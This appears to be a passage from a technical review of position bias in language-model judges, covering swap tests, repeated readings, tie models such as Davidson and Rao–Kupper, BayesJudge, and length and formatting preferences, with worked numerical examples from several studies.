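This matters if a developer reads the fitted scores as Bradley–Terry scores for single verdicts. The bread pair would have a fitted gap of 0.8 instead of 0.4, implying that A wins 69% of single comparisons instead of the true 60%. A true gap of 2 would be fitted as 4, implying a win rate of 98% instead of 88%. Halving the Davidson scores corrects this if the errors are independent. Rao–Kupper scores need no correction if the judge makes the same error in both orders.

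#### The direction of the flips

If errors are independent, flips towards the first position and flips towards the second occur in the ratio exp(2b) to 1, where b is the judge's pull towards the first position. A pull of 1 gives 7.4 to 1, and a pull of 2 gives about 55 to 1. The ratio doesn't depend on the quality gap between the answers, so if b is the same for every pair, the direction of one flip adds no information about the quality of those two answers. But the directions of many flips can be used to estimate b, and a developer who records only "tie" loses that information.

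A developer who keeps the direction of each flip can also check the model. If r is the ratio of first-position to second-position flips, ν should equal (√r + 1/√r) / 2. A ratio of 9 to 1, for example, implies ν = 1.67. A fitted ν well below the predicted value suggests that the judge's errors are partly shared between the two orders, while one well above it suggests that position bias varies from pair to pair.

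*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) also assumes independent verdicts with opposite position effects, but its model lets judges declare a tie. That option makes both kinds of flip rarer by the same factor, so the predicted ratio doesn't change. The paper reports flips in each direction for three judges that compared summaries of news articles.

| Judge | First position twice | Second position twice | Observed ratio, second to first | Ratio implied by the fitted bias |
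|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | 794 | about 12,000 |

The close match for the first two judges is encouraging but isn't an independent test, since Zhang and colleagues estimated the bias from largely the same verdicts. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had only one flip towards the first position, which is too few to estimate a ratio. The counts are better evidence against the opposite assumption, that a judge has a constant pull and makes the same error in both orders. If that were true of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all their flips would favour the second position, but dozens did not.

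Zhang and colleagues ran these judges at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer instead of sampling one, so the flips in both directions are unlikely to come mainly from random sampling. Swapping the answers changes the prompt, which may cause a new error that recurs every time the judge is given that prompt. *Independent* errors are independent across the two orders, but they can stay the same when the judge is given the same prompt again. This distinction matters for current judges because *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that language-model judges from 2026 repeat 91% to 98% of their verdicts.

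Many judges probably carry over only part of their error from one order to the other. Two equally good answers then flip less than half the time if the judge has no pull toward either position. If the errors were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, for instance, the judge would flip on a third of such pairs. Neither tie model is exact when the error carries over only in part.

### How much a flip reveals about the gap

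The probability of a flip can be written in nearly the same form under both assumptions:

Same error: P(flip) = sinh(|b|) / (cosh(b) + cosh(δ))
Independent errors: P(flip) = cosh(b) / (cosh(b) + cosh(δ)).

Here sinh(|b|) is the hyperbolic sine, (exp(|b|) − exp(−|b|))/2. If errors are independent, a flip is more likely than a consistent verdict exactly when the pull is larger than the gap.

The gap appears only in the denominator, which is the same in both formulas. A flip is therefore equally good evidence of a small gap under either assumption, for a given nonzero pull. In the earlier comparison, with the same margin in both models, a tie was weaker evidence under Davidson than under Rao–Kupper. Here the Davidson margin is twice as large, which makes up the difference.

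Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs with a gap of 0 and 1,000 with a gap of 2. A judge with independent errors and no pull flips on 500 of the close pairs and 210 of the others, so the chance that a flipped pair is close is 500/710, or about 70%. A judge with a pull of 3 flips on 910 of the close pairs and 728 of the others, so the chance is about 56%.

| Pull b | ν | Flips at gap 0 | Flips at gap 2 | Chance that a flipped pair is close | Flips to first and second position |
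|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 21% | 70% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 61% | 29% | 68% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 79% | 50% | 61% | 55 to 1 |
| 3 | 10.07 | 91% | 73% | 56% | 403 to 1 |

A recovered tie can therefore reflect both a small gap and the judge's bias. In this model, a tie always makes a small gap somewhat more likely, but this effect shrinks as the pull grows. With a very strong pull, the judge flips on almost every pair, so a flip leaves the chance of a small gap near its initial 50%. A mild pull matters little, since raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the chance of a small gap after a flip by only about three percentage points.

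Consistent verdicts become rarer as the pull grows, but each one is better evidence of a real difference between the answers, because a judge that names the same answer twice despite a strong pull has probably detected one. With no pull, 39% of the pairs with a consistent verdict are close, compared with 25% at a pull of 3.

The percentages also depend on how many close pairs the data contain. If only one pair in ten had a gap of 0 and the rest had a gap of 2, a flip by a judge with no position bias would raise the chance that the pair is close from 10% to 21%, so most of the recovered ties would still be wrong. This case may be more relevant to new judges, because *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* detected no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested.

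### When the judge ignores the answers on some pairs

In both tie models, ties disappear as the gap grows, because a large enough gap outweighs any fixed position bias. That fails if the judge sometimes chooses by position regardless of content, as it might when two answers are very long or a proof is too hard for it to evaluate.

Suppose a judge has independent errors and no pull, except that on 10% of pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, regardless of content. Its flip rate at a gap of 4 rises from 3.5% to 13%, and at larger gaps the rate never falls below 10%. A flip is then only about 4 times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 4, down from about 14 times without these pairs. A small share of such pairs therefore does the most harm at large gaps, where a false tie is most misleading.

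Awuni and colleagues consider a judge that ignores content and picks the first position with probability q at each reading, independently of the other reading. Its verdict flips when it picks the same position in both orders. The probability of this is q² + (1 − q)², which is at least one half. Under this model, Gemma's flip rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

A constant pull of about 2 would produce the same flip rate if the two responses in every pair were equally good, so the flip rate alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Testing pairs with a very large quality gap could. With a pull of 2 and independent errors, the judge would flip on 12% of pairs at a gap of 4 and 2% at a gap of 6, while a content-blind judge would still flip on 79%.

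Mistral-7B flips many of its verdicts on JudgeBench, as a judge that ignored the answers' content would. But the questions are hard, so Mistral-7B may have processed both answers and still failed to identify the correct one.

Neither the Rao–Kupper nor the Davidson formula has a term for a constant share of flips. When data contain such flips, either model can fit the ties on lopsided pairs only by raising ν, moving the scores closer together, or both. The fitted gaps between scores may then be too small, even on pairs the judge read properly.

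### When the pull varies from pair to pair

The pull may also depend on what the answers look like. In the experiments in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always declared a tie between identical plain answers. Order effects appeared when only one answer had citation-like formatting. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* concludes that these judges have no general position bias, only one that citations trigger. Identical answers are a weak test for general position bias, because a judge can easily notice that they are identical, and position could still sway it between two different answers of equal quality. The bias triggered by citations is enough to show that a single b can be too simple.

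Suppose half of the 2,000 pairs have a pull of 0 and half have a pull of 3, with equal numbers of close and lopsided pairs in each group. A pair whose verdict flips then has a 60% chance of being close and a 70% chance of having the strong pull, so the flip is better evidence about what triggered the pull than about the gap. If citations are the trigger, pairs in which only one answer has citations will be overrepresented among the recovered ties. Training on these ties would treat answers with and without citations as equally good, even where the citations make an answer better or worse.

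The direction of a flip now gives some information about whether a pair is close. In the same example, 70% of the pairs that flip towards the second position are close, compared with 58% of those that flip towards the first. Flips towards the second position come almost entirely from pairs with no pull, where flips depend more on noise and closeness.

Pulls in opposite directions can also cancel out in the totals. If half of the pairs have a pull of 2 towards the first position and the other half have an equal pull towards the second, the numbers of flips in the two directions balance, as they would for a judge with no pull, but ν is 3.76 instead of 1. Equal numbers of flips in each direction therefore don't show that a judge is free of position effects.

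Zhang and colleagues sketch an extension of their model in which the order effect depends on features such as the difference in length between the answers, but they leave testing it to future work. A judge that simply prefers longer answers is a separate problem. It picks the longer answer in both orders, so the developer records a win for that answer and the tie rule doesn't apply.

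## Can position pull be measured and separated from the judge's randomness?

A developer can estimate position pull from an ordinary swap test, as long as the record shows which position the judge picked on each flipped pair. To find out how many flips come from randomness, the developer needs a second test that shows the judge the same pair twice in the same order. Neither test measures the true quality gap, because a judge may also favour longer or better-formatted answers, and swapping the order doesn't remove those preferences.

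### Repeating a pair in the same order

A swap test changes the order of the answers, but it also runs the judge a second time. If the judge samples its output at random, the second run alone may change the verdict. To measure how often that happens, the developer sends some prompts twice unchanged and counts the verdicts that differ.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports both tests on 439 pairs from public DPO datasets. It compares language-model judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most typed decision models are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. Clef, for example, is built on Qwen3.8-27B, which the study also tested as an ordinary judge.

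Swapping the order of the answers changed almost the same share of Clef's and Qwen's verdicts, 13.9% and 14.8%, so the tie rule would recover about the same number of ties from each. But Clef gave the same verdict every time a prompt was repeated, so all its flips came from the swap. Qwen changed 8.9% of its verdicts when a prompt was repeated without a swap, more than half its rate with the swap.

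The study subtracts the repeat rate from the swap rate and calls the difference the excess. Suppose order would change the verdict on a share q of the pairs, chance would change it on a share r, and these overlap on a share s. With two possible verdicts, two changes cancel out, so the swap rate is q + r − 2s, while the repeat rate is r. The excess is therefore q − 2s, which can understate the effect of order but not overstate it, provided that chance is equally active in both tests. For example, if order changes 20 verdicts in 100 and chance independently changes 10, the overlap is 2, so the swap test shows 26 changes and the excess is 16.

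The table gives the results per 100 verdicts for all seven language-model judges and three of the eight typed decision models. The last column is the average change in an answer's share of the verdicts when the answer moves from first to second place. A negative number means the judge favours the first position.

| Judge | Changed on repeat | Changed on swap | Excess (95% interval) | Effect of moving to second place |
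|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.1 | 41 | 37 (32 to 42) | −39 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 26 | 21 (17 to 25) | −22.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.8 | 5 | 3 (1 to 5) | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.6 | 7 | 3 (1 to 6) | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.0 | 4 | 1 (−1 to 3) | −1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.9 | 15 | 6 (2 to 10) | −7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.3 | 15 | 6 (2 to 9) | −0.5 |
| Clef | 0.0 | 14 | 14 (11 to 17) | +8 |
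| Perplexity Decider | 0.0 | 8 | 8 (5 to 10) | 0 |
| Tev1 | 0.0 | 24 | 24 (20 to 29) | +18 |

Randomness, as measured by repeats, accounts for less than a fifth of GPT-4o's verdict changes when the order is swapped. For the five judges from 2026, it accounts for about a third (GPT-6.1 Sol) to three quarters (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Order affects these newer judges much less, so randomness makes up a larger share of the few changes that remain.

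The finding that none of the 2026 judges has a position bias depends on how the study defines bias. It counts an effect of order as a bias only if the whole 95% interval lies above 5 changed verdicts per 100. Four of the five judges show a statistically significant effect, and the intervals for Qwen and Claude Haiku 5.5 extend up to 10 and 9 per 100. It would be more careful to say that the effect is small in all five judges and only Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly below the study's threshold.

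Repeats are still needed at temperature 0, where Qwen changed 8.9% of its verdicts. Every language-model judge in the study wrote a short explanation before its verdict, and a small numerical difference early in the explanation can change that verdict.

### Fifty readings of the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. One answer in every pair came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. Yagubyan's flip rate, the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

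Individual questions vary widely around these averages. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, but its flip rate was above 40% on four others. A flip rate is also lower than the chance that two readings disagree. If 14% of readings are in the minority, two random readings disagree about 24% of the time. Calculating this question by question gives about 18% for GPT-4o-mini, twice the repeat rate of the least consistent 2026 judge in the table.

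However, Yagubyan describes the trials as repeats of identical evaluations but randomises the order of the answers from trial to trial. The flip rates therefore mix the judge's randomness with the effect of order, so a judge with a strong position pull and no randomness would also have a high flip rate. The same problem affects the temperature-0 test, where the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical variation in the provider's system, but position pull could also cause them.

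The paper also reports that the first-presented answer, labelled A, won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge (p = 0.024) and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini (p = 0.46). But A is also the label for GPT-4o-mini's answer, which can't have come first in every trial if the order was random.

The results fit better if A means GPT-4o-mini's answer than if it means the first position. On one reasoning question, both judges chose B in all 50 trials. If A and B were positions, both judges would have picked the second position every time on that question, whichever answer was there, and the first position every time on several others. A shared preference for one of the answers is a simpler explanation. The 21 majorities are therefore weak evidence of a position pull, since they may instead show that GPT-4o-mini favors its own answers, a possibility Yagubyan lists among the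 limitations.

A cleaner design would repeat the judgment in each order. Suppose a judge reads the bread pair 20 times with A first and names A 16 times, then reads it 20 times with B first and names A 7 times. The log-odds of A are 1.39 in the first order and −0.62 in the second. Half their sum, 0.38, estimates the gap, and half their difference, 1.0, estimates the pull. This works for a single pair only if the judge is random enough to give both verdicts in each order. If it named A 20 times out of 20 in either order, the log-odds for that order would be infinite, and the developer would have to combine many pairs.

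Typed decision models avoid this problem because they report probabilities. If those probabilities behave like the ones in the pull model, two readings are enough to estimate the gap and the pull for one pair. The probabilities also show order effects that don't flip a verdict. On roughly a fifth of the pairs in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapping the answers moved the typical typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict.

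### Less randomness can mean more flips

Taking the majority vote of repeated readings in each order before comparing the two orders reduces the judge's randomness but doesn't remove the position pull. Yagubyan found that a single reading matched the majority of all 50 readings 86.6% of the time, and that a majority of 11 readings matched it 95% of the time.

The judge in the earlier example, which has a pull of 1, flips on the bread pair 59% of the time with one independent reading in each order. With a majority vote of 11 readings in each order, it flips 84% of the time, because the extra readings make its preference for the first position more reliable. The vote almost always goes to A when A comes first and usually to B when B comes first.

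This happens because b measures the pull relative to the judge's random error. If the error halved and nothing else changed, b would double from 1 to 2 and δ from 0.4 to 0.8, and the flip rate would rise from 59% to 74%. Swapped verdicts can therefore show how strong the pull is relative to the error or the quality gap, but not its absolute size. For the same reason, a larger b for one judge at temperature 0 than for another at temperature 1 doesn't show that the first is more biased.

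The excess measures how many more verdicts change when the order changes than when nothing does, so it isn't a measure of b either. Two judges can both have a pull of 1 and a 59% flip rate on pairs like the bread pair but have different excesses. The first makes a new random error at every reading and changes its verdict on 39% of plain repeats, so its excess is 20 points. The second makes errors that depend on the prompt and don't change when the prompt is repeated, so its excess is 59 points.

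### Order effects without an overall pull

Perplexity Decider, another typed decision model built on Qwen3.8-27B, shows why a developer needs to know the direction of the flips as well as their number. It gave the same verdict every time a pair was repeated in the same order, but changed 8% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, so randomness can't explain its flips. About four in every 100 pairs flipped towards the first position and about four towards the second, so moving an answer to second place didn't change its share of the verdicts.

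Tev1 also repeated every verdict. It changed 24 verdicts per 100 when the order was swapped, with a net gain of 18 for the second position, so about 21 flips went towards the second position and 3 towards the first. Half the natural logarithm of the ratio of 21 to 3 gives a pull of about 1 towards the second position. The same calculation gives Perplexity Decider a pull of zero.

A judge like Perplexity Decider may have position pulls that differ between pairs and cancel out overall. Or it may react to any change in the prompt, so that swapping the order is just one of many edits that would change some of its verdicts. Comparing the swap with edits that keep the order can help tell these two cases apart.

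*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* includes two edits that should not affect the verdict. Adding a note that an assistant identifies as a software engineer changed about 2% of Perplexity Decider's verdicts. Putting the question and the two answers in separate fields, with the same wording, changed 1.7%. Swapping the answers changed 8%, so general sensitivity to edits probably doesn't explain most of the order effect. However, moving two whole answers is a much larger edit than adding a sentence, and neither of the other edits is fully comparable to it.

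Other judges are more sensitive to the wording or layout of a prompt. The layout change altered 9.4% of the verdicts of Clef Flash, a smaller relative of Clef, compared with 19% for the swap. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing the decision they asked for, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A flipped verdict from such a judge may have little to do with position, and a better estimate of b would not correct it.

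### Identical answers

Giving the judge two identical answers measures the pull more directly. The quality gap is then zero, so any preference must come from position or chance.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B as judges on 50 pairs of identical answers and let them declare a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second. No judge scored above 0.04, a difference of two verdicts out of 50. Soumik concluded that position bias in these models was negligible.

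The same judges were less steady on real answers. Soumik also had them compare 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the set of two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced. He recorded a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Judge | Ties in a single reading | Ties after the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 13% |
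| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 21% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4% | 17% |

Soumik explains the gap by distinguishing position bias, a consistent preference for one position, from position sensitivity, a tendency to change the verdict when the order changes. Perplexity Decider shows that a judge can be position-sensitive without an overall preference for one position. But Soumik's data don't establish this for the five judges. Soumik ran them at a temperature of 0.1 and didn't repeat comparisons in the same order, so randomness may account for part of the increase in ties.

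The test with identical answers seems to have missed a real pull in GPT-4o. In the results tabulated earlier, moving an answer to second place lowered its share of GPT-4o's verdicts by about 22 percentage points. With 26 changed verdicts per 100, that means about 24 flips towards the first position and 2 towards the second, or a pull of roughly 1.3. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the results probably differ because a judge can notice that two texts are identical and declare a tie.

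Removing the tie option would force a choice, and a pull of 1 should then produce 73% of picks for the first position. But when the answers are identical, a forced choice can measure a quirk of the software instead. When Tev1 assigns exactly 50% to each answer, the interface always returns the option shown first. If identical answers led to exact 50% splits, a test based only on the returned options would find a strong pull towards the first position, even though Tev1 favours the second position on pairs of different answers.

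Running one model twice on the same question, as Zheng and colleagues did, produces pairs that avoid both problems. The answers differ, so the judge has something to compare, and neither run has an advantage on average. One answer in a pair can still be better than the other, but these quality gaps should roughly balance out over a large sample.

### A tie model that keeps the order

All these tests run alongside the tie model. A developer can also build the order effect into the model itself. Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model does this with a multiplier on the strength of whichever item comes first. Writing the multiplier as exp(b), the probabilities when A comes first are

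P(A wins) = exp(b)λ_A / (exp(b)λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))
P(B wins) = λ_B / (exp(b)λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B))
P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_A λ_B) / (exp(b)λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_A λ_B)).

When B comes first, exp(b) multiplies λ_B instead. At b = 0 the order makes no difference, and the formulas reduce to Davidson's.

The model treats each reading as a separate observation, so the developer doesn't combine the two verdicts or recode flips. The tie parameter ν then describes only the ties that the judge declares. For the bread pair, with a gap of 0.4, a pull of 1 and ν = 0.25, the probabilities are

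| Order | A wins | B wins | Declared tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| B first | 31% | 56% | 13% |

The odds of A against B are about 4.1 to 1 when A comes first and 0.55 to 1 when B does. Their logarithms are 1.4 and −0.6, so half the sum recovers the gap of 0.4 and half the difference recovers the position pull of 1. This calculation leaves out ties because it uses only the ratio of wins.

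Suppose a developer combines the two readings by awarding a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both, and recording everything else as a tie. If the readings are independent, A wins 22% of the time, B wins 10% and 68% of results are ties, although the judge declares a tie in only about one reading in eight. Fitting the ordinary Davidson model to these results gives ν = 2.3 instead of 0.25. Almost all of the increase comes from combining two noisy readings and from position pull.

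Recording which answer came first helps only if the data contain both orders. If A always comes first and wins 80% of the decided comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 1.4. That fits a gap of 1.4 with no pull, a gap of 0.4 with a pull of 1, or a gap of −0.6 with a pull of 2, in which case B is the better answer. More readings in the same order would not distinguish these cases.

Zhang and colleagues prove this for their own model. They also prove that forced choices can't show how often a judge would have declared a tie, which is also why developers can't estimate ν without ties in the data. In a simulation, they replaced each tie with a random choice between A and B, and after 1,000 pairs their model underestimated the probability of a tie by about 10 percentage points. The error disappeared when they kept the ties.

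Forced choices in both orders are enough to estimate position pull, but they can't replace a tie option. If a judge that had to choose picks a different answer in each order, counting the pair as a tie doesn't show whether the judge would have called the answers equal.

### Estimating the pull from flips

BayesJudge, the model of Zhang and colleagues, applies the same idea to human and AI judgments together. Each pair has one number for the preference between the answers, θ, and another for its tendency to produce ties, τ. Each AI judge has a position bias β. When A comes first, the probabilities of A, a tie and B are proportional to

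exp(θ + β) : exp(τ) : exp(−θ − β).

When B comes first, β changes sign but θ doesn't, so the judge's verdicts in the two orders together contain information about both. Each pair's contribution to the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of those two verdicts.

For a single judge with the same pull on every pair, this is the Davidson–Beaver model with a differently scaled tie parameter. The scaling matters when several judges compare the same pair. BayesJudge uses the same τ for all of them, so a judge with a stronger pull tends to declare fewer ties. BayesJudge also estimates how each human rater's labels depart from the model's inferred verdict, for example by often picking A when B is better.

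The real data come from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored each summary, and Zhang and colleagues turned the scores into preferences for 1,000 pairs of summaries. The AI judges compared each pair in both orders.

If errors are independent, half the logarithm of the flip ratio estimates b, so the flip counts already given for these judges give a quick estimate to compare with the fitted one. The table omits the sign because all three judges favour the second position.

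| Judge | Flips to first, second | Pull from flip counts (95% interval) | Fitted β | Fitted pull, 2β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27, 273 | 1.16 (0.96 to 1.36) | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38, 68 | 0.29 (0.09 to 0.49) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1, 794 | 3.34 (2.5 to 5.2) | 2.35 | 4.70 |

The fitted β is much smaller than the pull estimated from the flip counts, mostly because the two are on different scales. BayesJudge adds β to one answer's exponent and subtracts it from the other's, which changes the log-odds between them by 2β. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2β is close to the flip-count estimate.

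For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the flip-count estimate of 3.34 and BayesJudge's fitted value of 4.70 still look far apart, but the flip-count estimate depends on a single flip towards the first position. With two such flips it would be 2.99, and with none it would be infinite. Its 95% interval, about 2.5 to 5.2, includes the fitted value. BayesJudge can give a more definite estimate because it also uses consistent verdicts, declared ties, human labels and prior assumptions. All three intervals are probably too narrow, since many pairs share an article or a summary and aren't fully independent.

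The uncertainty matters for lopsided pairs. A judge with independent errors that must pick a winner would flip on 93% of equally good pairs with a pull of 3.34 and on 98% with a pull of 4.70. With a quality gap of 4, the rates would be 34% and 67%. The two estimates would therefore give a developer very different answers about how many of Claude-Haiku-4.5's recovered ties hide a large difference in quality.

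Zhang and colleagues also tested BayesJudge on simulated judges whose bias they had set themselves. For a judge with no bias, the estimate was 0.01. For a judge with β = 2.0, it was 1.40, which is 30% too low, although they describe the recovery as accurate. On the scale of b, this is a pull of 2.8 instead of 4.0, so the predicted ratio between the two kinds of flip would be about 270 to 1 instead of about 3,000 to 1. The model's stated uncertainty kept shrinking as the data came in, despite this error.

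One likely cause is BayesJudge's prior, under which most values of θ lie within about 1 of zero. Four fifths of the simulated pairs had values clustered around 2 or −2, and pulling those estimates towards zero would also make the bias look smaller. The approximations that let the model update after every pair may have added to the error.

Estimating the bias still helped a great deal in the simulation. The model gave the observed verdicts on unseen pairs about 1.7 times as much probability as a version that assumed no position bias. This average comes from data in which one of the two AI judges had a very strong pull by design, so the benefit would be much smaller for a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

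Both estimates of the pull also assume that the judge's errors in the two orders are independent. If errors partly carry over from one order to the other, fewer flips go against the pull, and half the log ratio overestimates the pull. Repeating prompts can't show whether errors carry over in this way.

### Biases that a swap leaves in place

Even a perfect estimate of the pull wouldn't make a judge's verdicts a measure of quality. Suppose the judge adds w to the log-odds of B in the bread pair because B is longer. Its log-odds for A are then δ − w + b when A comes first and δ − w − b when B does. Half the difference is still b, but half the sum is now δ − w. If δ and w are both 0.4, half the sum is 0, so the judge treats the answers as equal although A is better, and more swaps wouldn't reveal the error.

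Soumik measured judges' preference for longer answers with pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. Using the swap test with the tie rule changed these scores by at most 0.16, in no consistent direction.

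Formatting had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose with the same content by 0.68 to 0.76. The swap test changed this preference by no more than 0.06. Some of the preference could reflect a real advantage in readability, so Soumik and a second annotator judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference is large.

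A fixed correction for length would soon be out of date. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padding the worse answer had little effect on the 2026 judges, but padding the better one lowered their typical accuracy from 97% to 85%. The same padding raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 95%, because it favoured the padded answer. Subtracting the older judge's length bonus from the newer judges' scores would therefore worsen their bias against padding.

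Separating quality from these preferences requires outside information, such as human labels or pairs with a known better answer, but human raters disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues used BayesJudge to predict raters' held-out labels on the test pairs. Adding AI verdicts to the human labels raised accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for experts but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for crowdworkers. The two groups evidently valued different things in a summary, and the AI judge's verdicts were closer to the experts'. The preference that remains after removing position pull therefore depends on whose labels the developer treats as the standard.

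## Are the answers in flipped pairs closer in quality?

The answers in flipped pairs are probably closer in quality on average. Judges flip more often when the two answers come from equally strong models than when one model is clearly better. But the largest study of this link measures the quality gap with the same verdicts it tries to explain, and many flips happen on pairs with a clear difference. Even when a person or a judge explicitly declares a tie, the two answers aren't always equally good.

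### Consistency rises with the measured gap

The main evidence comes from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which shares its main title with a different paper by Soumik. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. On MT-Bench, each judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of Vicuna-13B and had to name a winner. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, each judge compared the answers of 10 models with a human's and could declare a tie. They put the total at over 150,000 judgments in the abstract and more than 100,000 in the main text.

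The judges' consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 57% for Claude-3-Haiku to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. To find out whether closeness in quality explained the flips, Shi and colleagues calculated each model's win rate against a fixed opponent, counting a win in both orders as one point and a tie or a flip as half a point. The quality gap is the distance between that win rate and 0.5. If a model wins six out of ten questions in both orders, loses one, and the verdict flips on the other three, its win rate is 0.75 and the quality gap is 0.25.

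Consistency was lowest for models with a win rate near 0.5 and rose as the win rate approached 0 or 1. This held for each judge and on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues conclude that the quality gap strongly affects position bias, but note that "exceptions are common", because individual results scatter widely around the fitted curves.

#### Why the measure is partly circular

This win rate already treats a flip as a tie, which is the assumption a developer would want to test. Shi and colleagues chose this approach because, they argue, calculating win rates from consistent verdicts alone would overlook answers of comparable quality. However, each flip also moves the measured gap towards zero.

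When the judge can't declare ties, the link is exact. If a model wins a share w of the consistent verdicts, then

measured gap = consistency × |w − 0.5|.

Suppose two judges compare the same answers and both favour one model in 90% of their consistent verdicts. The first flips on 10% of the pairs, which gives a gap of 0.36. The second flips on 50%, which gives a gap of 0.20. A plot of many such judges' results would show consistency rising with the gap even if no judge flipped more often on close pairs.

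The problem remains when each judge is analyzed separately, because if a task produces many flips for some other reason, such as very long answers, the measured gaps on that task shrink too. The formula also caps the gap at half the consistency, so a gap of 0.4 requires a consistency of at least 80%, and the curve must rise at both ends.

The low consistency in the middle of the curve is more informative, because the formula doesn't require it. A model could win half of its questions in both orders and lose the other half in both orders, which would give a gap of zero and perfect consistency. Two models can therefore be equally good overall even when their answers to every question differ clearly in quality.

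### Measuring the gap without the judge's own verdicts

An experiment avoids this circularity if it uses something other than the judge's verdicts to determine which pairs are close. Feng and colleagues did this by varying which models wrote the answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of pairs from models of very unequal strength and on 25.0% of pairs from a single model. This is better evidence that flipped pairs are close in quality than Shi and colleagues' curves. However, answers from one model also resemble each other in style and structure, which could make them harder to tell apart even when one is better.

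Peer review provides another outside measure of quality. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences, and their review scores. They paired papers from the same conference whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation, partly because they expected less position bias when the gap was large. A language model then read extended abstracts of both papers and judged whether the second was better in a particular respect, such as theoretical rigour or storytelling. It voted three times on each question, with the papers' positions randomised.

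Bao and colleagues left out pairs of papers with similar scores, and the judgments were consistent across positions 77% of the time. If flips came only from close pairs, the figure should have been much nearer to 100%. But the judge wasn't asked which paper was better overall, and two papers with very different scores can be equally rigorous. Some of the inconsistency may also be randomness. Without close pairs for comparison, the 77% doesn't show whether consistency would have been lower on them.

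Their results do show that consistency depends on the question as well as the pair. The model's three votes agreed more often on the later criteria, which mostly concern presentation and how a paper connects to other work, than on early ones such as rigour, even though the papers were the same. A verdict may therefore be inconsistent because the criterion is hard for the judge to apply, even if the papers differ on it.

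#### What one judge misses, another may see

In the MT-Bench results of Shi and colleagues, Claude-3-Haiku flipped on 43 of every 100 pairs and GPT-4 on 18. Even if all of GPT-4's flips were among those 43 pairs, it still named the same winner in both orders on the other 25. So GPT-4, the better judge, had a stable preference on more than half of the pairs that a developer would label as ties because Claude-3-Haiku flipped.

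GPT-4's preference means that GPT-4 could tell the answers apart. It doesn't prove that one answer was better, because the preference could reflect a bias, for instance towards longer answers.

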